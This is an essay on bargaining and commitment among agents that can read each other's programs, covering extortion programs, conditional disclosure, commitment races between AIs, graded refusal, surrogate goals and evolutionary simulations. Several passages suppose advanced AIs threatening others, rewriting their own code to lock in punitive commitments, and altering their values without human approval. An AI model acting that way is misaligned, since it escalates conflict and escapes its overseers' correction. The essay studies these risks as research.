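Suppose one player hands in program A. Against a program that always cooperates with it, A defects 60 percent of the time and cooperates the other 40 percent. Against any other program, it always defects. The second player hands in program B, which cooperates with exactly this program and defects against all others. (There is no circular reasoning here. B only compares texts, and A can work out from B's code what B will do.)

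When they meet, B cooperates, and A defects with probability 0.6:

A earns 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2

B earns 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2

B's owner cannot get a better deal by changing programs. Any replacement that always cooperates with A also gets 1.2. If the replacement ever defects against A, even one time in a thousand, A always defects, and the replacement gets at most 1.

A's owner can't gain by replacing A either. B defects against every program but A, so any replacement gets at most 1, whether it is kinder than A or slightly greedier, defecting 65 percent of the time. B's refusal to cooperate with other programs keeps the extortion from rising above 60 percent. If B cooperated with everyone, A's owner would replace A with a program that always defects, and get 5.

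The extorter could have asked for slightly more. When A defects with probability d, B earns 3(1 − d), which is at least 1 as long as d is at most 2/3. At d = 2/3, A earns about 4.33 and B earns 1, which is what B's owner can guarantee himself.

The opponent most needs to inspect A's promise to cooperate 40 percent of the time. Once the opponent has decided to cooperate, A would earn more by always defecting, so A's owner has to bind it to the promise. An opponent who could not verify this would expect to get 0 by cooperating, and would defect. A's threat to defect needs less inspection, since defecting is A's best reply to a defector anyway. Like an honest partner that commits to share equally, this extorter depends on its opponent believing its commitment to share a little.

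A also needs the right victim. Its results against four opponents follow from the rules already given:

| Program A meets | A earns | The other earns |
|---|---|---|
| Program B | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| A program that always cooperates | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| FairBot | 1 | 1 |
| A copy of A | 1 | 1 |

FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. A never cooperates with certainty, so FairBot finds no proof and defects, and then A defects too. FairBot in effect ignores A's threat, although Barasz and colleagues designed it only to avoid being cheated. It gets 1 by refusing, instead of 1.2. A's owner also gets 1, but would have got 3 by submitting a FairBot.

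### Sharing secrets and being simulated

Inspection can reveal facts as well as commitments. This matters because countries can end up in a war neither wants just because one doesn't know how strong the other is. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, analyze an example in which one country offers to split a territory and the other either accepts or fights.

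Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 1, and each loses 0.1 if they fight. The first country can offer the second a share of the territory to avoid war. The second country wins 70 percent of the time if its army is strong and 30 percent if it is weak, so it expects 0.6 from a war if strong and 0.2 if weak. The first country thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the army is strong. Offering 0.6 would always avoid war and leave the first country with 0.4. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when the army is weak and expects 0.2 from a war when the army is strong, which averages 0.68. So it offers 0.2, and the second country fights if its army is strong.

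In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, a strong country could avoid this by letting inspectors in. But the inspectors would also find a weak point in its defenses, and the first country could then launch a sneak attack. The strong country does better to keep the inspectors out, so the war goes ahead.

DiGiovanni and Clifton make disclosure conditional. A program reveals its owner's secrets only to a program that will reveal its own and then keep to the agreed plan. If any program departs from this, the others punish it and reveal nothing to it. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved a folk theorem for such programs: every efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, can be an equilibrium. Conditional disclosure removes the reason for the war but does not determine the terms of the peace. In the numerical example, any settlement that gives a strong second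 country between 0.6 and 0.8 is at least as good for both sides as fighting.

An opponent who reads an agent's whole program may find private information stored in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for the strategy separate from the secrets. Alternatively, copies of both agents could inspect each other inside a sealed system that reports only what the agents' rules allow. They write that neither current institutions nor current AI systems have the degree of transparency and commitment that their theorem assumes.

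*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) examines a one-sided case, in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn exactly what it will do. When lack of trust is the only obstacle, both can gain. In the paper's example, Alice could let a company's AI manage her $100,000. Honest management would earn each side $25,000, but the AI could also steal everything, so she doesn't use it. If she can simulate the AI for $7,000, then in one equilibrium the company cheats only 7 percent of the time. Alice then gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000.

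In other games, simulation hurts the player being simulated. When one side's gain is always the other's loss, as in guessing the other player's number, being simulated never helps and often hurts. Simulation can even leave both players worse off. Kovařík and colleagues describe two business partners who would each make 100 from a joint project, after which one would protect her share with a password. If the other can easily simulate her choice of password, he will steal the money. She foresees this and refuses to start the project, so neither makes the 100.

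Being simulated can also be an advantage, much like being the driver in Chicken whose rule is "always straight". In one game studied by Kovařík and colleagues, the simulating player gets 2 and the other gets 1 if simulation is impossible. With free simulation, there is also an equilibrium where these payoffs are reversed, because the simulated player can in effect move first and leave the other to adapt. They assumed, however, that a player who simulates always makes its best reply to what it learns, so it can't refuse a bad offer on principle the way a program written to reject lopsided terms can.

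### Many equilibria and no rule for choosing

The folk theorems establish which outcomes are possible, but not which one players will reach. Kalai and colleagues compared the problem to a real estate office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They thought the two would probably manage this if they could talk beforehand. But if the two want different contracts, they may still disagree, and each may arrive having already signed its favorite. Barasz and colleagues acknowledged a similar gap in their own work, noting that programs like FairBot can turn other games into bargaining problems but offer no insight into how to resolve them.

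Selection might determine which equilibrium a population reaches. Critch and colleagues left open when a population containing their wary program would evolve to reward cooperation that others can verify. Duclaux and colleagues have since used the replicator equation to simulate selection among eight programs. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium, yet every population they sampled ended in full cooperation. In some populations only the wary program survived, but in most it coexisted with unconditional cooperators and a version of tit-for-tat.

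This is encouraging for cooperation between inspectable agents, but none of the eight programs could extort an opponent, because each one either cooperates with certainty or defects with certainty against a given opponent. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a victim that cooperates with a sure defector gets less than it would by defecting, so it has no reason to give in. An extorter has to randomize, as program A does, to make giving in slightly better for the victim than refusing.

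## What happens when both sides can commit never to yield?

Program A earns 4.2 against B but only 1 against a copy of itself. Each owner therefore wants to choose A first and to make sure the other finds out before choosing.

### The race to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that advanced AI systems could get caught in such a contest. He considers agents that choose solely by the consequences they expect and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. He also calls them cowards because they give in to a credible threat whenever refusing would leave them worse off, even if someone created the threat just to exploit them. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can dictate terms to the other, as on Parfit's island.

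Concern for reputation usually limits this. Even an agent of this sort won't give its lunch money to a school bully if that would invite more bullying later. But reputation matters less when a single encounter has very high stakes, or when nobody else will hear about it.

Which agent moves "first" here depends on how much each knows about the other when it chooses, not on which chooses earlier. Suppose one AI works out in February what its rival will demand, adjusts its own plans to fit, and commits in March. The rival commits in June without having thought about the other AI at all. The rival has still moved first, because its demand shaped the other AI's demand without being shaped by it.

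This makes knowledge a disadvantage. An agent that reads its opponent's program before choosing its own rule will adapt to what it reads, and an opponent who expects this has a strong reason to write a harsh program. So each agent is under pressure to commit before it has learned much about the others or thought much about the problem. Kokotajlo notes that such agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing early. A friend of his, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. If she had been able to bind herself to that threat, she could have been hurt when they refused.

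### Two definitions of a fair split

Commitments never to yield can lead to disaster even when neither side is greedy. In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs think about game theory for a while and then rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other draws the line at the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they end up locked into all-out war.

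The Nash solution is the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Suppose the AIs are dividing 10 units of some resource, and the second AI has no use for more than 5. The Nash solution gives them 5 each. The most they could hope for is 10 and 5, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first AI twice as much as the second, or 6⅔ and 3⅓. If the first insists on 6⅔ and the second on 5, each asks only for what it considers fair, but together they want 11⅔ units.

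Kokotajlo argued that AIs may not avoid threats and costly fights just because these are fairly rare among people. An AI could make a devastating commitment just by altering its code, he wrote, whereas people can hardly decide on a whim to devote their lives to revenge. Others would also find the AI easier to believe, and might find it harder to retaliate against. He added that people do threaten and fight one another, especially where there is anarchy. He was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem, but thought the stakes were high enough to justify much more work on preventing them.

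### When incompatible demands end in breakdown

Economists have modeled bargainers who commit without seeing each other's commitments. Suppose two people are dividing a pie of 10. Each can give up a small amount to try to bind himself to a demand, and the attempt succeeds with probability q. If only one succeeds, he gets his demand and the other gets the rest. If neither succeeds, they split evenly. If both succeed and their demands add up to more than 10, both get nothing.

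Binding oneself to a demand of 5 or less wastes money, because a person who just waits does at least as well. Any two demands above 5 clash, so anyone who binds himself may as well demand the whole pie. When both try this, each averages 5(1 − q²) before subtracting the cost. Someone who waits while the other tries averages only 5(1 − q). With q = 0.8, trying brings 1.8 and waiting brings 1. But when both try, their demands clash 64 percent of the time, and both would have been much better off if neither had tried.

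If attempts to commit always succeed, waiting becomes the best reply to someone who is sure to demand everything. The game then has two equilibria in which one person takes the whole pie, and a third in which each person commits at random. If committing costs 0.1, each person in the third equilibrium commits 98 percent of the time, and both get nothing about 96 percent of the time.

Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, considered people who could back down from their demands at a cost that only they knew. According to Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, Crawford showed that disagreement can occur, and that every equilibrium carries some risk of it when high costs are unlikely. Weak commitments can have this effect because they make it less dangerous to be greedy. Suppose two people are dividing 10, binding oneself is free, and both try to bind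 themselves to 5. If attempts succeed 80 percent of the time, someone who tries to take everything instead averages 2.6, so he is better off sticking to 5. If they succeed only 20 percent of the time, he averages 5.6, because the other person will probably be able to give in.

Commitments that wear off can delay agreement. In the model in *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments lapse at random and negotiators can then commit again, which leads to a war of attrition.

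When there are more than two parties, the voting rule matters. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* analyzes negotiators who can declare in advance that they will reject any proposal giving them less than some minimum. It finds that if everyone has to agree, there is always an equilibrium in which some of the potential gains are lost, but that under any majority rule, including one that requires a large majority, every equilibrium is efficient. This is probably because the others can leave a stubborn negotiator out of the deal, which isn't possible with only two parties.

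People in the laboratory demand less than the theory predicts. Chlass and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, let players bind themselves before an ultimatum game. When only responders could do this, they had the same incentives as proposers in an ordinary ultimatum game but demanded less. This gives some reason to doubt that people take every chance to commit. It is weaker evidence about agents that selection or training has shaped to earn as much as possible.

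Inspection can come too late to prevent a clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, gave an example in a 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource, but neither can verify the other's commitment until after a delay. Both may lock in the demand before either finds out what the other has done. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if the two turned out to be incompatible, but it might fear that the other would exploit this by demanding more.

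### Refusing some of the time

The main reply to these worries is that a greedy commitment benefits whoever makes it only if somebody gives in to it. Parfit's threat-ignorer never gives in, but if the threatener has already committed, full refusal guarantees the worst outcome for both.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk and decision theory, proposed refusing unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* applies his idea to bargaining and to threats. Suppose two sides are dividing 10 units and the responder thinks 5 is fair. If the other side demands d, an amount above 5, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/d. The demander then expects slightly less than d × 5/d = 5, so it would have done better to ask for 5.

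| Demand | Chance of acceptance (just under) | Demander's average (just under) | Responder's average | Responder's payoff from always accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 | 4 |
| 8 | 62.5% | 5 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.56 | 1 |

Against a fixed demand for 8, a responder using this policy loses an average of 0.75 compared with always giving in, while one who always refuses loses 2. The two sides together lose an average of 3.75 of the pie. A commenter on the post suggested accepting with a probability equal to the share offered. That rule also makes 5 the most profitable demand, but it accepts an offer of 4 only 40 percent of the time, while Yudkowsky's accepts it 83 percent of the time.

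Graded refusal is especially useful against terrible threats. The earlier threat-fulfiller demands 8 out of 10 and will otherwise carry out a threat that leaves each side with −100. The target can push his average below 5 by refusing just over one time in 36. The target then averages about −0.8, compared with 2 from always giving in and −100 from always refusing. If the threat would leave each side with −1,000, refusing just over one time in 336 is enough, and the target averages about −1. In both cases the target averages roughly 3 less than by always giving in, because a worse threat needs fewer refusals.

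That depends on the threat hurting the threatener too. Suppose he loses only 1 by carrying it out, while the target still loses 100. The target now has to refuse more than a third of the time, and averages about −32. Most targets would accept only a far smaller loss to discourage a demand for an extra 3 units, so graded refusal gives little protection against someone who can do great harm at little loss to himself.

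Graded refusal also deters only weakly. A demand for 8 earns almost as much from a graded refuser as a demand for 5, so the larger demand earns more overall if even a few of the people the demander meets always give in. If everyone else refuses outright, demanding 8 earns more only when more than five people in eight always give in. A compromise is to accept the demand for 8 half the time. The demander then averages 4 from each refuser, so demanding 8 earns more than demanding 5 only if over a quarter of the people he meets always give in. This extra deterrence lowers the refuser's average from 1.25 to 1.

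*Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) presents a parallel from economics in which each player chooses how tough to be, and being tougher always makes a breakdown more likely. The only equilibrium is an even split, although a more risk-averse player gets less. Graded refusers create the same link between toughness and breakdown on purpose.

Repeated offers create a problem, as the discussion of Yudkowsky's rule showed. Someone could first demand 9, which the responder accepts a little more than half the time, then offer an even split if refused, and get about 7 on average. The responder can prevent this by rejecting every early offer or by refusing to reopen talks after a rejection. But the other side may have an honest reason to return with a better offer. For example, it may have tried the alternatives and found them worse than expected.

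Another objection starts from the fact that a driver swerves to avoid a boulder rolling down a hill, since refusing to swerve would not deter boulders. An agent that wants others to give in therefore has a reason to make itself look like a boulder. The post's author answered that one should swerve for natural boulders but not for those that someone made in order to influence drivers. That requires knowing where the boulder came from, and MacIntosh's theory has the same difficulty with desires acquired for the sake of a threat. The same problem can arise in ordinary business, where a company may send out customer service staff who have no authority to negotiate, so that arguing with them is useless.

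### Agents that do not respond to refusal

DiGiovanni (2023) objects in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that a policy of refusal solves the problem only if others adjust to it. The refuser doesn't adjust to others' demands, to avoid being exploited. A greedy agent can reason the same way, deciding that many others will comply as long as its demand is unconditional. If the refuser cites its visible commitment to reject high demands as a reason to ask for less, the greedy agent can cite its own visible commitment as a reason to stop rejecting them.

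DiGiovanni doubts that all sufficiently capable agents would come to share one standard of fairness and one way of reasoning about bargaining, though the difficulty would disappear if they did. The best bargaining method depends on the opponent, so AIs that have dealt with different opponents may learn different methods. Selection within one population could then produce agents that get along well with each other but badly with outsiders.

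DiGiovanni does not expect extreme demands to be the norm, since a wider range of agents will accept a fair demand. But an agent that cares little about the costs of conflict, or is very confident that others will back down, may rationally risk making an extreme demand. Both sides would regret a war afterward, but that doesn't mean either was foolish to gamble on avoiding it.

Some writers suggest that sufficiently advanced agents would not need to race because they would be "updateless". An updateless agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned certain facts. If it finds out that its opponent has committed to a harsh demand, it can ignore this, just as if it had committed earlier itself. DiGiovanni points out that if two such agents ignore each other's demands, they are again playing Chicken as if neither could see the other's choice. With the payoffs used earlier,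 going straight is the better bet for a driver who thinks the other is more likely than not to swerve, so if both drivers start out thinking this, they crash.

*Open-minded updatelessness* proposes a partial fix. When an agent learns of a possibility it had never considered, it revises its original beliefs and works out what it would have committed to under the revised ones. This could help the two AIs in Kokotajlo's example if one had never heard of the other's definition of fairness, but not if they knew about both definitions and each preferred its own.

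In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) expects updateless agents to do worse on average in complex environments, because they hold on to mistaken starting beliefs and fail to coordinate. Soto also questions the common assumption that superintelligent agents would be clever enough to avoid such failures, because their opponents would be superintelligent too, and the problem would get harder as the agents got better at solving it.

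### Thinking first and looking later

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) makes the case for optimism. It argues that a superintelligence would not have to hurry, because it only needs to commit before learning about the other side's commitment. It can think for as long as it likes without simulating its rivals, then commit, and only then look at what they have committed to. The essay dismisses agents that commit without thinking as either too stupid to have much power or created by something more intelligent, in which case one is really dealing with the creator.

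Two careful agents could still make demands that overlap slightly, so the essay adds graded penalties. Suppose both claim 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49 percent, plus another half a percentage point for every point its own final share falls below 51. They end up with 47 percent each, which wastes only 6 percent of the pie. But the penalties grow quickly with the overlap. If both had claimed 60 percent, as in the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, the same rule would leave them with 20 percent each.

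Within days, the essay's author reported a potentially fatal flaw. A careful agent might add an exception to its policy and give in to any agent that committed to an extreme demand before knowing about the exception. This seems harmless, since the exception can't have encouraged an agent that didn't know about it. But if all careful agents add the exception, an agent that commits early and without thinking wins. The author still thought the penalties might keep a small overlap from turning into a catastrophe. A commenter suggested that refusing an extreme demand can still deter the earlier decision to make it, which the author found plausible but possibly not enough.

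### Making conflict less destructive

If some clashes are unavoidable, agents could try to make them less harmful. Yudkowsky suggested that when two agents disagree about what is fair, each should offer a series of compromises that are worse for itself and slightly worse for the other. If the first agent thinks the fair outcome gives both sides 100, it might next offer to take 98 and leave the other 99, then 96 and 98. The two eventually meet at a bargain that wastes some value but avoids a fight, and neither gains by starting from a greedier idea of fairness. DiGiovanni replied that an AI that expects its opponent to back down anyway may refuse to take part, because the opponent would then have less to fear from conflict and might demand more.

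Safe Pareto improvements are meant to avoid this. They change how agents bargain so that every side is better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. The Center on Long-Term Risk credits Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2022) with the first formal model. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair, and in the main examples they keep making the same demands as before. For instance, two sides could agree that if talks break down, they will simulate a war and accept the result instead of fighting a real one.

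A surrogate goal does something similar for threats. Suppose an AI guards a library, and its designers make it care slightly more about a worthless blue disc than about the books. It will now concede as much to save the disc as it would have conceded to save the books. If smashing the disc is slightly easier than burning the library, a threatener will prefer to threaten the disc. When the AI refuses, the threatener smashes the disc and the books survive. In the earlier example, where the target refuses one threat in 36, a surrogate goal would raise the target's average from about −0.8 to about 1.9, measured by what it originally cared about.

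The threatener has to believe that the AI's goals have really changed. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* considers what happens if he doesn't. He threatens the books, and the AI, which still cares about them, responds much as it would have before, so the surrogate goal fails without doing any harm. Inspectability helps here because a threatener who can read the AI's goals can see that threatening the disc will work.

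According to the 2026 agenda, advanced AIs would likely adopt safe Pareto improvements without being pushed, but this could fail in several ways. Agents may disagree about which improvement to use, which would bring back the bargaining problem they were trying to escape. They may also make higher demands because they expect conflict to do less harm. An opponent will then want proof that an agent would have demanded just as much without the improvement, which means verifying what it would have done in a situation that never arose. An agent arguably has to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitment, so that whoever sets the demands also has something to lose if a threat is carried out. Developers might also rule the method out by accident. For example, a strict ban on an AI changing its own values without human approval would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal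 if no human were left to ask.

Selection makes the problem of higher demands worse. In the earlier game of Chicken, selection stopped with half the drivers always going straight and everyone averaging a payoff of 2. If a safety device raised the payoff from a crash from 0 to 0.9, crashes would do less to hold back the drivers who always go straight. They would spread to ten elevenths of the population, and everyone's average payoff would fall to about 1.2. A safe Pareto improvement helps everyone as long as demands stay the same, but selection may raise them.

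### Delaying commitments

A mandatory delay would give agents time to notice that their commitments clash. Suppose two agents can make credible commitments only by entering them in a shared registry, where each entry becomes binding after an hour. Before the hour is up, each agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its entry. Only the agent that registered second may make its decision depend on the other's, for example by withdrawing only if the first agent keeps its entry. If both have registered "always straight" in a game of Chicken, the second can therefore avoid a crash without giving up the chance to go straight if the first withdraws. Both agents know this, so both have good reason to expect the second to swerve.

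The decisions have to stay sealed because an agent that could prove early that it would keep its entry would start a new race. Sealing them is hard when agents can read each other's programs, since an agent's rule may reveal its decision. The registry also fails if agents can bind themselves elsewhere, for instance by rewriting their own code. And the second agent might still keep its demand to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Even when the registry works, it gives the better outcome to whoever registered first, so agents still have a reason to hurry, although they are less likely to crash.

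## Does selection favor tough bargainers when their toughness is visible?

Delays and registries are for agents that choose their own commitments. Selection can act on agents that don't choose theirs, and whether it spreads a harsh rule depends on whom the agents with that rule meet. An invented population of drivers playing Chicken, with the same payoffs as before, shows how much the outcome depends on these encounters.

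### Four kinds of driver

All the drivers can read one another's rules. Obstinate drivers always go straight. Responsive drivers swerve for anyone who will go straight and for one another. Threat-ignorers swerve for peaceful drivers but never for one who insists on going straight. Threat-fulfillers go straight against drivers who will yield and swerve for everyone else. We assume that two threat-fulfillers both swerve when they meet. Each cell gives the earnings of the driver named on the left.

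| | Meets responsive | Meets threat-ignorer | Meets obstinate | Meets threat-fulfiller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Responsive** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Threat-ignorer** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Obstinate** | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **Threat-fulfiller** | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

As before, obstinate drivers spread through a responsive population until they make up half of it, and the average falls from 3 to 2.

Threat-ignorers can prevent this if there are enough of them. In a peaceful population, a newcomer who always goes straight gets 4 from each responsive driver and 0 from each threat-ignorer. Once threat-ignorers exceed a quarter of the population, the newcomer averages less than 3 and its type dies out. But threat-ignorers do worse than the responsive drivers they protect. When a threat-ignorer meets an obstinate driver, it crashes and gets 0, while a responsive driver swerves and gets 1. If mutation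 keeps producing a few obstinate drivers, selection slowly reduces the share of threat-ignorers until it drops below a quarter, and then obstinate drivers can spread.

Threat-fulfillers have the opposite effect, because they leave threat-ignorers alone but bully responsive drivers. Against them, threat-ignorers earn 3 and responsive drivers earn 1. When both kinds of ruthless driver are present, threat-ignorers do better than responsive drivers as long as more than a third of the ruthless drivers are threat-fulfillers.

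These drivers all belong to one population, but buyers and sellers form two, and buyers bargain only with sellers. If more than half the sellers always go straight, buyers do better by swerving, which makes going straight even more profitable for sellers. Eventually every seller goes straight and every buyer swerves, so nobody crashes, but sellers earn 4 and buyers earn 1. *Sampling dynamics and stable mixing in hawk-dove games* (2021) shows that this outcome depends on how agents learn. If some agents choose based on the actions of a few opponents, or the payoffs of a few agents on their own side, both populations can settle on the same mixture of tough and yielding play. The paper offers this as a reason that buyers and sellers of houses both tend to bargain hard and that their negotiations often fail.

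### A pie of known size

In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, Ellingsen (1997) studied selection among bargainers who can recognize each other's strategies. Some are obstinate, meaning their demands never change, and others are responsive. Ellingsen found that if everyone knows the size of the pie, evolution favors obstinate agents who insist on at least half, and every bargain ends in an even split.

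With a pie of 10, the reasoning is roughly this. Responsive agents split evenly with one another and earn 5. An obstinate newcomer that demands 8 gets 8 from each of them, so its type spreads until it makes up 60 percent of the population, where everyone averages 3.2. An agent that demands all 10 would then average 4, so greedier agents take over and the responsive agents disappear. Eventually everyone demands everything and nobody gets anything. A few agents that demand 5 can then spread, because they do no worse than the rest against greedy agents and earn 5 whenever they meet each other.

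Agents that always demand 5 are much harder to displace. Suppose they share a population with responsive agents. An agent that demands the whole pie gets 10 from each responsive agent and nothing from the others, so it averages less than 5 as long as fewer than half the agents are responsive. Smaller demands are easier to resist, since a demand for 8 averages more than 5 only if more than 62.5 percent are responsive.

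In *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, Dawid and Dermietzel (2004) restate the result in terms of neutrally stable populations, meaning those in which no small group of newcomers can earn more than the residents. The only such populations are ones where more than half the agents always demand half the pie and the rest are responsive. The responsive minority gets even splits because greedy agents can't survive when so few others will yield to them.

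An earlier version of the work, Ellingsen's *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (1995), describes the winning strategy as accepting any share of at least half and rejecting anything smaller. A bargainer who follows this rule is as stubborn as Schelling's house-buyer with his bet, but insists on only half.

### When nobody knows how big the pie will be

A fixed demand is a disadvantage when circumstances vary. Ellingsen found that in sufficiently noisy environments, responsive agents survive alongside greedy, obstinate ones, and some negotiations end in conflict. The 1995 version gives "flexibility attracts greediness" as the reason.

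For example, suppose the pie is either 6 or 14, with equal probability. Obstinate agents have to name an amount before they know which, while responsive agents can wait until they know. If all the obstinate agents ask for 3, they always agree, but they leave 8 units unclaimed whenever the pie is large. If they all ask for 7, they get nothing whenever it is small. Responsive agents split whatever there is and average 5, so they can invade either population.

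But agents that always demand 6 will spread in a responsive population until they make up half of it, because responsive agents concede 6 whatever the size of the pie. Everyone then averages 4.5, and an agent with any other fixed demand would average less. An agent that always asks for 5, for example, would average only 3.75. One meeting in eight ends without a deal, because both agents demand 6 from a pie of 6.

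Agents could avoid much of this trouble by committing to a share instead of an amount. In the example, a population can resist every fixed demand if most agents ask for half of the pie, whatever its size, and the rest are responsive. A program could easily follow such a rule, but both sides have to agree on how big the pie is, and each may know something about its value that the other does not.

### How an even split breaks down

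The even split is also less secure if new types keep appearing. According to Dawid and Dermietzel, Carpenter's *Evolutionary Models of Bargaining* (2002) simulated Ellingsen's setup with 1,000 agents and no mutations. The simulations mostly stayed close to the replicator equation and reached a stable even split only if enough agents obstinately demanded half.

Dawid and Dermietzel's own simulations had 100 agents, who met at random for 50,000 periods and could demand any number of tenths of the pie. Agents occasionally copied the rule of a more successful agent, with a 1 percent chance of picking up a random rule instead. When all the agents were obstinate, nearly everyone soon demanded half and kept doing so. When Dawid and Dermietzel added responsive agents, the even split kept collapsing.

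In one typical run, almost everyone obstinately demanded half until shortly before period 20,000, when many agents became responsive. Every bargain still ended in an even split. Around period 23,000, mutation produced a few agents that demanded the whole pie. They did so well against the responsive agents that they soon replaced everyone else, and with nobody left to exploit, almost every negotiation failed. Sometimes agents that demanded more than half settled into a mixture with agents that asked for exactly the remainder. Responsive agents prospered in such mixtures, but their return allowed the greediest agents to spread again. This instability lasted almost 10,000 periods, until agents that demanded half took over again.

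Responsive agents spread before the collapse partly by luck and partly through selection. In this game, a responsive agent always does at least as well as one that always demands half, and sometimes better. It gets 2 out of 10 from an agent that demands 8, while one that always demands half gets nothing, and it also gets more from an agent that asks for only 2. Nearly every mutant therefore gives responsive agents a slight advantage, and their spread leaves the population open to invasion. The drivers who ignore threats become less common relative to responsive ones in the same way.

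How long a collapse lasted depended largely on how many other agents' earnings an agent could see. In one set of simulations, each updating agent copied the most successful of 5, 30 or 100 agents. The table shows how far demands were, on average, from an even share, as a percentage of that share.

| When agents update | Best of 5 | Best of 30 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together, every 50 periods | 44% | 17% | 7% |
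| All together, every 5 periods | 18% | 15% | 10% |
| Separately, every 50 periods on average | 31% | 34% | 17% |
| Separately, every 5 periods on average | 26% | 15% | 8% |

When agents copied the best earner among all 100, collapses were more frequent but much shorter, because the whole population could abandon a disastrous rule at once. With a pie of 10 and everyone updating together every 50 periods, agents averaged 4.6 when they could see everyone's earnings and about 3 when they could see only five agents' earnings. Seeing others' earnings thus helped to restore the even split that visible strategies had undermined.

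These simulations deducted nothing from an agent's payoff for reading its opponent, and a small deduction might have made the even split more secure. If everyone demands half, reading doesn't help, so a responsive agent that loses 0.1 per meeting by reading gets 4.9 while the others get 5. It would do better than the agents that demand half only if more than one agent in 20 demanded 8. *Recent models for adaptive personality differences*, a review of work on animal behavior, describes a similar pattern in a trust game, where giving up some payoff to learn about others is worthwhile only if they differ enough in trustworthiness.

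Wasteful equilibria can be weakly stable even when players recognize each other's types, and efficient equilibria can be unstable. Banerjee and Weibull (1993) showed this with a general model in *Evolutionary Selection with Discriminating Players*. Some earlier examples had suggested that agents who recognize types would escape wasteful outcomes, but Banerjee and Weibull found that those examples were not robust.

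### Giving in for nothing

In Dawid and Dermietzel's simulations, greedy populations destroy themselves partly because responsive agents concede the whole pie to anyone who demands it. An agent offered nothing is indifferent between accepting and refusing, so the modeler has to choose how it breaks the tie.

The choice matters a great deal. If responsive agents refuse when they would get nothing, and demands are whole numbers out of 10, the greediest demand that can succeed is 9. Agents that demand 9 spread until they make up four-fifths of the population. The rest are responsive, and everyone averages 1.8. No other fixed demand does better. An agent that always demands 5 averages only 1, so a few fair agents cannot spread. Parfit's slave-owner faced a similar limit and could also take almost everything.

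If agents can make demands in tenths of a unit, the greedy ones ask for 9.9 and everyone averages about 0.2. An even split would still be stable once established, but a population that started out responsive might never reach it. In *On efficiency, tie-breaking rules and role allocation procedures in evolutionary bargaining*, Poulsen (2004) found that under certain tie-breaking rules, the amount bargainers waste approaches the entire surplus as the number of possible demands grows to infinity.

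Poulsen (2003), in *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, found that tough behavior survives selection in a two-stage version of the Nash demand game and can waste almost the whole surplus. In the ultimatum game, selection eliminates tough behavior as long as the proposer cannot directly observe the responder's commitment to reject low offers.

For example, suppose each proposer has a pot of 10 to split with a responder. If proposers cannot tell responders apart and offer everyone 2, a responder who rejects anything below 5 gets nothing, while one who accepts gets 2. If proposers can see each responder's rule, they offer 5 to the one who insists on it and as little as possible to the one who accepts anything, so the tougher responder earns more.

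It also removes the limit that crashes place on greed in Chicken. Only the responder has a binding rule here, so two such rules never clash, and a responder who visibly insists on 9 gets 9. If agents took each role half the time and always made their best reply when proposing, selection would favor ever greedier responders. Everyone would still average 5, because each would get 9 in one role and 1 in the other, and nothing would be wasted unless proposers started committing themselves too.

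### When toughness costs some deals

Real toughness comes in degrees, and a bargainer may lose some deals by it without losing them all. Heifetz and Segev's *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* (2004) models it as a bias. A tough seller comes to feel, while bargaining, that an item is worth more to her than it really is, and a tough buyer feels that it is worth less to him. The other side sees the bias and adjusts. Selection depends on what the bargainers really gain, and over time the population comes to consist of moderately tough individuals. (Economists have applied the same approach to altruism and spite.)

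Heifetz, Segev and Talley (2004) give an example in *Market Design with Endogenous Preferences*. In dollar terms, an item is worth between $0 and $100 to each side, and neither knows its exact value to the other. The seller names a price, the buyer makes a bid, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the price. Even without any bias, both sides misstate their values somewhat, so they trade only if the item is worth at least $25 more to the buyer than to the seller.

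Now let either side be biased by $10. The formulas in the paper give these average gains per meeting:

| | Other side unbiased | Other side tough by $10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Unbiased** | $7.03 | $5.13 |
| **Tough by $10** | $7.40 | $5.40 |

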